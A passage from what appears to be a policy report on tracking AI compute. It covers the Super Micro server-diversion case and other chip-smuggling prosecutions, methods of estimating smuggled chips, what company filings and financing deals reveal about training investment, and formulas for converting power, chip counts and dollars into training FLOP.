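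The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered the servers and falsely claimed it would use them itself. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

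Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for the rest of the period. The total diverted could be anywhere between $510 million and $2.5 billion, though press reports often give the higher figure.

Accounts also differ on when the scheme began. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) puts the start at around 2024, while *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) puts it at around October 2023. The defendants were allegedly still deceiving inspectors in December 2025, so the scheme and its cover-up lasted about two years.

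On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a wider indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, as a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he arranged shipments to China and used his own companies to hide the real buyers, including the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and customers with ties to the Chinese military. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors told reporters that Shao also owns a company that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Megaspeed is not a defendant and has said that its business is lawful.

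Only Sun has pleaded guilty. He did so on four counts on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. No jury has heard the evidence, so most of the details here are still allegations.

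### What the inspectors saw

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious and, as Company-1 bought more, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

In August 2025, Super Micro audited a warehouse where Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers. According to the allegations, the real servers were already in China, so the defendants had filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again, with labels and serial numbers. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

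CSET rated physical inspections as one of only two reliable ways to check where chips are, but an inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers would miss a good replica. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would expose it, as would a location check that requires the chip to reply.

The compliance team also wanted to know whether Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to show that it did. Outsiders could have investigated how much space Company-1 had without relying on its documents.

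In another case, an order for 27 restricted servers came to about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers, or about 71,000 chips if each server held eight, a common number. Servers with newer chips cost more, so the real number was probably lower.

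Running 71,000 H100s takes about 100 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. Analysts could look in satellite images for the cooling equipment and power supply that a data center of that size needs, which are much harder to fake than leases. Company-1 could have said that its servers were still in storage, where they would need almost no power, and the warehouse audit suggests it did say this. But a customer that keeps buying AI chips while its earlier purchases are still in storage deserves a closer look, because the chips lose value as newer ones arrive.

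### How the scheme came to light

The March release does not explain what first alerted investigators, which could have been Super Micro's audits, a tip or something else. In December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the investigation had been going on for over a year, so it must have begun by early December 2025 at the latest, around the time of the Commerce Department's inspection or before it. The inspectors may already have had doubts about Company-1 when they arrived, in which case the visit did not test how well routine inspections find diversion.

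The evidence prosecutors have made public is mostly messages between the defendants, false documents and camera footage, and none of it came from tracking the chips. Some of the messages discussed where in China the servers should go, which no check at the warehouse could have revealed.

The August audit came about three months after the weeks when $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China, and the charges came ten months after those weeks. Investigators probably knew a good deal before they charged anyone, but a buyer who put the servers to work immediately could have finished a large training run before the case became public.

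The Megaspeed allegations show how a customer blocked by name could try to buy through another company. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article written with AI tools from the indictment and an Associated Press report, says that the server maker put Megaspeed on hold in late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June. CEO Jensen Huang said this was because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, according to a Fortune report cited in Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

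If the allegations are true, Super Micro had correctly identified a risky customer but could still have unknowingly sold to it. A list of banned customers works only if the seller knows who the customer is, whereas a record tied to each chip would still apply after the chip changed hands.

### The other federal cases

Three of the other cases are large or detailed enough to compare. Figures for the Florida and Texas cases come mainly from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), a small news site's summary of court documents. Details of the California case come from Kovar and from the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

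| Case | Value | Chips | First shipment to charge | Charge or plea | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.89 million in payments from China | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | About a year | Four people charged, November 2025 | Wire transfers, fake contracts |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million, including attempted exports | H100s and H200s | About a year | Owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 | False shipping labels |
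| EarthMade Computer, California | More than $300 million | Servers with restricted GPUs | About three years | Owner charged, September 2026 | Payments, false end-user documents |

Prosecutors seldom reveal what first exposed a scheme, so the last column lists evidence they have described. They may have collected that evidence only after a tip or a customs search.

In a fifth case, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* says they tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company.

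Several of these schemes left clues unrelated to the chips' location. Janford Realtor had the name of a property company, and the U.S. Department of Justice says the defendants used false paperwork and fake contracts. Avellar recommends that exporters compare a customer's stated purpose with public records of its business. That check takes little effort, and it should at least have raised questions about a property company buying AI chips.

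EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies have little use for AI servers of their own, so the payments suggest that somebody else was the real customer. A bank might have noticed this without knowing anything about chips, but the indictment came almost two years after the last of those payments.

The quality of customs data depends on how exporters describe their goods. Hao Global labelled its shipments "adapter modules" and "computer servers", according to Dennis. The first label could mislead a customs officer, and the second is accurate but doesn't distinguish a restricted AI server from an ordinary one.

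### Estimates of total diversion

Dennis estimates that the four main cases total about $974 million, including $510 million for Super Micro. Counting the full $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases instead of the $510 million would raise the total to nearly $3 billion. At the EarthMade price of about $35,000 a chip, these totals equal roughly 28,000 to 84,000 chips over about three years.

Independent estimates of all diversion, detected or not, are even less precise. In the best known, published in 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The central figure for that one year is well above the total for all the prosecuted cases, but the low end is below it.

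The number of smuggled chips is so uncertain that estimates of what they could train vary widely. If they were all H100s in one cluster, 10,000 of them would take nearly three years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, while 300,000 would take about five weeks. In practice, smuggled chips would probably have many owners, which would make a single large run harder.

Analysts can approach the total in several ways, and each leaves out something different.

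**Scaling up known cases.** This method starts with the chips in detected schemes and divides by the share of diversion that the authorities detect:

total diversion = detected diversion ÷ share detected

If the known cases involved 84,000 chips, the total number smuggled would be 168,000 at a detection rate of 50 percent and 840,000 at a rate of 10 percent. Nobody knows the detection rate, so a more accurate count of the known cases would do little to narrow that range.

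Analysts can look for smuggled chips by comparing one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports. The gap that Juniewicz found between Malaysia and China is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, or about 85,000 at the EarthMade price. This method does not depend on anyone getting caught, but legitimate trade can also produce gaps, for example when two countries classify the same server differently. It would also miss chips that enter China under a false description, as some of Hao Global's might have, or that pass through countries with no suspicious gap.

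Many of the chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not attribute to an owner probably belong to small, law-abiding companies, so the number of unattributed chips is closer to an upper limit on diversion than to an estimate of it.

These methods can count the same chips, so their results shouldn't be added together. For example, a server that went from Malaysia to China might appear in a court case, a trade gap and the count of chips with unknown owners. Rough agreement between the results would be somewhat reassuring, but their ranges are so wide that they would agree under many different assumptions.

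Even the estimated 71,000 chips in the Super Micro case would be about 0.35 percent of the world's stock, too few to show up as missing in estimates based on company accounts. They might still be enough to train a frontier model in about five months.

### What enforcement can cover

Avellar reports that, as of July 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, was struggling to carry out even its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, which Avellar thinks would still not be enough. The Super Micro defendants allegedly moved servers worth more than that within a few weeks, and BIS also has to enforce controls on many goods other than chips.

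Avellar therefore suggests saving physical inspections for high-risk exports and using cheaper checks more widely. The smuggling cases reveal weaknesses in several of the alternatives:

- Video inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to stage. If replicas might fool an inspector in the room, they would be a greater danger on a video call.
- Checks based on a chip's response time reveal little while it is boxed, which is when Company-1's servers allegedly disappeared.
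- Checks on a customer's identity take place before export, so they can't reveal a later resale.
- Private auditors could do more inspections than BIS can. But if a seller can arrange for a friendly auditor, as Chang allegedly did, somebody else needs to choose and supervise the auditor. Avellar proposes that BIS accredit them.

CSET recommends following up failed response checks with inspections, which could have exposed the replicas. If every exported chip had to respond to a check within a few months of delivery, Company-1 would have had to explain why thousands of machines had not responded, and inspectors would have had a reason to open the boxes and turn on some of the machines.

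Nvidia has played down how much diversion occurs. In May 2025, Huang told reporters that there was no evidence of it. By December 2026 he was more cautious, testifying to the Senate Banking Committee that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably occurred at its "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic reports. Huang also told lawmakers that Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips, but promised to investigate.

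The prosecutions support Huang's point about distance. Nvidia sold to a server maker, which sold to Company-1, which allegedly passed the servers to brokers with customers in China. That distance explains why Nvidia might not know how much diversion occurs, but it is not evidence that the amount is small. Nvidia also earns money on chips that others later divert, so neither the company nor Huang is a disinterested witness. The charges do not accuse either of taking part.

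### Which schemes get caught

The prosecutions cover only schemes that investigators detected and decided to charge. If the allegations hold up, the cases can show that a tracking method failed at least once, and they set a minimum for how much diversion occurred. They can't show how many schemes went undetected, or how often tracking succeeds, because smugglers who give up after failing to buy chips aren't prosecuted.

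The four main known cases are probably unusual in that they all involve an American company or a defendant working in the United States, where prosecutors can get bank records and seize phones. A scheme run entirely from Asia would be harder for them to discover and prosecute. Even in the Super Micro case, two of the people charged are out of their reach.

Large schemes may also be easier to find than small ones, since they need more people and money. If so, the known cases could contain a large share of all diverted chips but a small share of all schemes. Large schemes could instead be harder to find, because a very large operation could pay for better false records or count on government protection. The cases that reach court would then be the work of amateurs. There is not enough evidence to tell which is closer to the truth.

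Smuggling trends are hard to infer from prosecutions because charges come long after the shipments. In the cases with known dates, the gap was about one to three years. Much of the diversion in 2026 will not appear in court until 2027 or later, if ever. A rise in prosecutions could equally reflect more smuggling or more investigators at BIS.

One way around the selection problem is to inspect servers at random instead of following suspicions. Suppose inspectors chose 300 exported servers at random and found every one where it should be. They could then say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of exported servers were missing:

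0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If 1 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips were missing, that would be about 200,000 chips, twice as many as a training run like Grok 4's used. To bring the upper limit on missing chips below 100,000, inspectors would need to check a sample of about 600 servers and find every one. A well-funded agency could manage that number, but inspectors would also have to confirm that each machine was real and working. The sample would have to come from a complete list of servers and their declared locations, which BIS does not have.

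## What company filings and financing deals show about training investment

BIS has no complete list of where exported servers are, but the companies that own most of the world's AI chips publish their accounts. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are all listed on US stock exchanges, where investors can sue them for false accounts and officials can prosecute, so the totals are fairly trustworthy. It is much harder to work out from these totals how many AI chips a company bought, or whether anyone used the chips for training.

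### What listed companies have to publish

Companies listed in the United States report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The largest must file a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, within 40 days of the quarter's end, and a longer, audited annual report, Form 10-K, within 60 days of the year's end. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for example, covers April to June. A company selling shares to the public for the first time files a prospectus, usually on Form S-1.

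These rules exist to protect investors. They require a company to disclose facts that are important to its finances, but no rule makes it count its AI chips or give their locations. AI spending therefore appears under general headings, at different times:

| Entry | What it covers | When AI spending appears |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Buildings, servers and other long-lived assets | Around delivery or payment |
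| Finance leases | Rentals that resemble a purchase | When the lease starts |
| Operating leases | Other long rentals | When the lease starts |
| Leases not yet begun | Signed rentals of assets that aren't ready | When the company signs |
| Purchase commitments | Orders for equipment, energy and services | When the company signs |
| Revenue backlog | Customer contracts not yet delivered | When the customer signs |
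| Debt prospectuses | Loans or bonds and the assets behind them | Often before construction |

Alphabet's backlog shows demand for computing rather than spending on it. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* defines the backlog as commitments in customer contracts, mainly for Google Cloud, that the company has not yet counted as revenue. This would include a contract to store a bank's records as well as one to train a model.

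### Reading Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) covers the year to June 30, 2026, and its entries are typical of what the big cloud companies publish.

**Property and equipment.** In its filings, Microsoft groups computer equipment with software, so the same figure covers AI servers, ordinary servers and storage. On earnings calls, it has also said what share of its capital expenditure went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. That is the closest it comes to giving a figure for AI chips, but the share includes CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any server.

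**Finance and operating leases.** Microsoft counts finance leases in its capital expenditure but not operating leases, so how a lease is classified affects the headline figure. A lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies often take to mean at least 75 percent. BTW Media reports that Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years in July 2026. A 15-year lease on a new building used to cover 100 percent of its assumed life and now covers 60 percent, which makes it an operating lease.

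This change lowered Microsoft's expected capital expenditure for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although management said its investment plans were the same. An analyst who missed the change and used Epoch AI's assumption of $38 billion per gigawatt could have concluded that Microsoft had cancelled 0.4 gigawatts of computing. In October the forecast fell again, to $170 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes this to other companies delivering capacity late. By Microsoft's account, none of the $20 billion drop came from a decision to build less.

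By June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. These leases stay off the balance sheet until they start. BTW Media notes that Microsoft does not disclose the locations, the landlords, the power capacity or how much will start each year. The total is strong evidence that Microsoft expects to use far more data center space, but a satellite analyst can't use it to locate any of the sites.

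Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that Azure, its cloud business, brought in more than $100 billion in the year, up 41 percent. That figure includes revenue from databases, storage and other services that need no AI chips. Microsoft also said it had added 88 data centers during the year, but did not give their sizes.

An outsider can use these entries to set an upper limit on what Microsoft spent on AI chips, but needs other information to estimate the actual amount. This is one reason Epoch AI starts its ownership estimates from Nvidia's revenue instead.

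### Annual spending and future commitments

The combined forecast for the four largest spenders rose between January and October 2026, even though Microsoft lowered its own twice. Fitzgerald gives these figures for capital expenditure, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | more than 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
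| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | more than 640 | 720–740 |

They spent over $210 billion of this between July and September, 84 percent more than in the same months of 2025. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 2026 spending by five technology companies at up to $828 billion. None of these totals is for AI alone. Amazon's spending, for example, also includes warehouses.

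Future commitments are much larger. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together promised to spend more than $3 trillion, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese financial news site. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The Next Web credits the $3 trillion count to Bloomberg and notes that the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

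Adding the $3 trillion of commitments to a year's capital expenditure would risk counting the same money twice, because much of it later becomes capital expenditure. If a company orders $10 billion of servers in October 2026 for delivery the following March, the order is a $10 billion commitment in its 2026 accounts, and the same servers are $10 billion of capital expenditure in its 2027 accounts. Other commitments, such as electricity contracts and operating leases, never become capital expenditure and are instead recorded as running costs over many years.

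The $3 trillion probably also includes some double counting between companies. For example, Meta rents computing from Google and Oracle. Meta's promise to pay Google and Google's order for the chips it needs to serve Meta both count as commitments.

Developers' commitments are just as hard to add up. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figures from the prospectus Anthropic published in October. Anthropic had $417 billion of computing contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, some lasting 20 years, and another $125 billion to $150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments would take about 25 years to spend, so Anthropic clearly expects to use much more computing than it does now.

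*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments in the same prospectus at roughly $800 billion. The prospectus also describes $125.2 billion of leases for computing that Anthropic will arrange more directly, and deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. Adding both to Forlini's total gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which may explain the difference. But if her total already includes some of those deals, the larger figure counts them twice.

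A company's spending plans are weaker evidence than its contracts. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised the computing bill it presented to investors by $256 billion between February and July. The increase may reflect new contracts or only a more optimistic forecast.

### When someone else owns the chips

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue was then less than $9 billion, so it could not pay for the equipment outright. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, all of it taken on by other companies.

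The chips belong to AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle, which is a company created for one transaction. The deal works like this:

1. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages agree to lend AI XPV $34.5 billion.
2. AI XPV receives the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and uses it to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems.
3. Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
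4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

Broadcom supplies parts of the TPU systems, so it benefits when Anthropic uses more of them. Its promise to support part of the debt also makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders charge 5.75 percent on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion it does not support, although that $4.5 billion is also riskier because its lenders are repaid last.

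AI XPV buys the systems, so they do not count as purchases in Anthropic's capital expenditure, and an analyst who looked only there would miss them. An analyst could just as easily count the same equipment more than once, because it can appear as AI XPV's debt, suppliers' revenue, Anthropic's lease commitment and Broadcom's guarantee. Adding the four together would make $34.5 billion of equipment look like more than $130 billion of activity.

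Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers, which they will own and rent to Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply them to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

| Site | Main developer | IT power (MW) | Debt ($ billion) | Debt per MW ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.20 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.73 | 8.4 |
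| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.30 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.25 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.70 | 13.3 |

This is much better information than Microsoft gives about its $329.1 billion of leases. It includes the site, the developer, the power capacity and the eventual user, and Epoch says the companies raised the money before construction began. One reason is that TeraWulf is small enough for its future to depend on a $3.2 billion project, so it has to tell its shareholders about it, whereas a lease of that size would be 1 percent of Microsoft's total. An outsider looking for a large company's data centers may therefore learn more from its landlords' filings than from the company's own.

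The debt alone would be a poor guide to capacity. It ranges from $7.7 million to $13.3 million per megawatt across the five sites, probably in part because the loans cover different shares of the cost. A rich company or a government can also build with its own cash, which leaves no lenders' documents.

Lenders to AI XPV have a more direct interest in the chips than most investors, because the systems are their security if Anthropic defaults. They release money as equipment arrives, so they presumably check that it has arrived. Those checks are private, but a government enforcing a limit on training could require lenders to share the results.

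### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Many of the companies that sell computing to AI developers also own part of them. According to InterCapital, an investment firm, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google and Microsoft have also invested heavily in Anthropic and rent computing to it. Forlini reports that all three also buy Anthropic's products.

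Suppose Anthropic spends the first $5 billion of Amazon's investment on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon uses the money to buy chips. News reports could then describe $5 billion of investment, $5 billion of cloud revenue and $5 billion of capital expenditure. These add up to $15 billion, but Amazon would have bought only $5 billion worth of chips. An outsider estimating computing capacity would therefore count only the chip purchase.

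Central banks worry about these links because they could spread financial stress. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected companies to raise about half of this from outside, mostly as debt. In November 2026 it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread.

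The Bank is concerned that lenders may not know who will bear the losses if AI profits disappoint. If a central bank with legal powers to question lenders finds the deals opaque, researchers who rely on public documents to monitor AI training will probably miss some of them.

### Why spending says little about training

Even a perfect record of who bought AI chips would not show who uses them. Cloud partners own almost all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, Microsoft records the capital expenditure. OpenAI's spending would appear as a cloud computing expense in its accounts, if it publishes them.

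Suppliers' filings sometimes contain clues about an AI company's chip use. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch thinks this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. If so, the filing confirms that OpenAI uses a lot of Nvidia's chips, but it doesn't give an amount.

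Google and Meta own most of their AI chips, but they use them for many purposes. About half of the computing that Google uses for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents it to outside customers and runs Google's own models for companies. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, accounts for slightly less than half of Google's total. Meta uses much of its computing to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Outside analysts thought that this took about half of it in mid-2025, before Meta shifted its priorities towards frontier models.

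Epoch calculates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. These estimates are more tentative than Epoch's usual work, but they suggest that most of the spending on AI chips by then had gone to something other than the leading developers' models.

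A developer's cloud spending is more direct evidence of its training investment than its cloud provider's capital expenditure, but it can still mislead about how much computing capacity the developer has. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Yet according to an OpenAI memo to investors, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, about three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's and Google's chips. The memo may also be wrong, since OpenAI was describing a competitor.

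OpenAI and Anthropic have also accounted differently for some of the same kinds of work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let their customers use Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the computing and counts all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing when Microsoft's customers used its models in this way, and it counted only 20 percent of the resulting revenue. Epoch thinks the choice of accounting method could change estimates of a developer's computing by 10 to 25 percent.

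### How developers divide their computing

Leaks or prospectuses have revealed in some detail what four developers spend on research and on serving users. Epoch AI compiled the figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI row splits the company's reported cloud bill equally between research and serving users, because OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between them.

| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Computing for serving users | Research share |
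|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports of near-final projections, so they are less certain than the Chinese companies' audited accounts. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models. Epoch treats this figure as covering all research and development, including experiments. Epoch calculated the $2.7 billion cost of serving users from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, which puts that cost at 60 percent of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue.

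Denain and Wu point out that the Z.ai figure covers only fees paid to outside computing companies, but Z.ai also owns some equipment that its prospectus does not list separately under research. MiniMax rents all its research computing, so its figure should be more complete.

OpenAI's case shows how little of a developer's spending may go into a released model. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (财联社, 2026) reports that about $19 billion of this went to research and development, including researchers' pay. Research computing came to about $8 billion. If final training runs took about a tenth of that, as Denain and Wu estimate for 2024, they cost about $800 million, or a little over 2 percent of OpenAI's total spending.

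That last step has a large margin of error because it applies one year's share to another year. Even if the true cost were three times as high, a company could double its largest training run without an unusual change in its total spending. Spending can also rise sharply without a larger training run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026. Subtracting the $5.6 billion for the second quarter leaves about $3.3 billion for the first, so the expense rose by roughly two thirds from one quarter to the next. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled over the same period, and new customers could account for much of the extra computing.

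Billing records would be far more informative than totals. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports from the leaked accounts that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion went to Microsoft. Microsoft must know how many chips it rented to OpenAI and for how long. A monitor with access to Microsoft's invoices could therefore have followed a large part of OpenAI's computing in 2025 without seeing OpenAI's own books, though the invoices might not show which chips were training a model.

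### Private companies, China and state funding

Private US companies generally don't have to publish their accounts. OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public about six months after the year ended, and only because someone leaked them to the writer Ed Zitron. The Financial Times then confirmed them. Anthropic's first detailed public accounts came with its plan to sell shares. Outsiders can't rely on a leak or a planned share sale to provide this information when they most need it, and a company that wanted to keep its spending secret could stay private.

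The Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their computing costs because they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. Larger Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also publish accounts, but they report capital expenditure for the whole group, as Amazon does. Huawei, which is unlisted, discloses even less.

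Some state-controlled companies publish their investment plans, including China's three main telecom operators, which have shares listed in Hong Kong. Direct spending by a ministry or army is harder to follow because it may appear only within a broad budget heading, or not be made public at all. A government could also pay a private company to train a model under a secret contract.

US securities law lets the head of a federal agency, acting with presidential authority, excuse a company cooperating on national security matters from the normal duty to keep accurate accounting records. Other governments monitoring an agreement with the United States would have to allow for the possibility that a company's public accounts omit a secret project.

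## Turning megawatts, chips or dollars into training compute

An observer can get megawatts from satellite images, a number of chips from supply-chain records, and dollars from company accounts. Training limits are expressed in FLOP, so the observer has to convert these figures. The arithmetic is simple, and Epoch AI publishes most of the constants. The last step is harder because the observer has to estimate how much computing a site did from how much it could do.

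### The formulas

An observer who knows a site's facility power can work through five steps:

1. IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE
2. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
3. Computing speed = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip
4. H100-equivalents = computing speed ÷ 1.979×10^15
5. Training compute = computing speed × share of chips in the run × utilisation × duration in seconds

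Server overhead covers the processors, memory and links that share a server with the AI chips. Epoch AI sets it at 1.53, based on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 system. IT overhead covers the switches between servers and the machines that manage them. Epoch sets it at 1.14, based on an Nvidia reference design. The product of the two is 1.74, so for every watt of AI chip power, the other IT equipment uses 0.74 watts.

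Someone who already has a count of chips can start at step 3. Step 4 is only for comparing sites, and step 5 does not use it. The PUE has to match the power figure, so peak PUE goes with a site's maximum power, and average PUE, which is lower, goes with a month of meter readings.

### One gigawatt for 90 days

Suppose a large cloud company fills a data center with GB200 chips and puts all of them on one training run.

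| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.2 GW ÷ 1.2 | 1 GW |
| Chips | 1 billion W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) | About 480,000 |
| Computing speed | 480,000 × 5×10^15 FLOP/s | 2.4×10^21 FLOP/s |
| H100-equivalents | 2.4×10^21 ÷ 1.979×10^15 | About 1.2 million |
| Training compute | 2.4×10^21 × 100% × 35% × 7.8 million seconds | 6.5×10^27 FLOP |

The result is about 13 times the training compute of Grok 4.

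Epoch's hardware inputs agree well with published specifications. Nvidia lists 720×10^15 FLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 chips, or 10×10^15 per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, which doubles the rated speed by skipping zeros. Most training does not use sparsity, so Epoch halves the figure to 5×10^15. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives the same speed and a chip power of 1,200 watts. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists power supplies totaling 132 kW per rack, 1.53 times the power of the 72 chips, which matches Epoch's server overhead.

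SemiAnalysis also gives an all-in figure of 1.87 kW per chip, including a share of the cooling, while the example uses 2.09 kW without cooling. At SemiAnalysis' figure, the same gigawatt would power at least 535,000 chips, 12 percent more than in the example.

Product names cause larger mistakes than these. A GB200 "superchip" contains two AI chips, but industry sources that give a number of GB200s usually mean individual chips, according to Epoch AI. An observer who took that number to mean superchips would double the chip count.

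### Starting from dollars

Epoch's cost estimate gives two ways to get from money to power:

IT power in GW = total capital cost ÷ $38 billion

IT power in GW = spending on servers and networks ÷ $26 billion

A company that spends $13 billion on AI servers and networks is therefore buying about half a gigawatt, or 240,000 GB200s. When Epoch AI launched its data center database, it used $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, before IT overhead. Dividing by 1.14 to include that overhead gives $38.6 billion, so the two estimates are almost the same.

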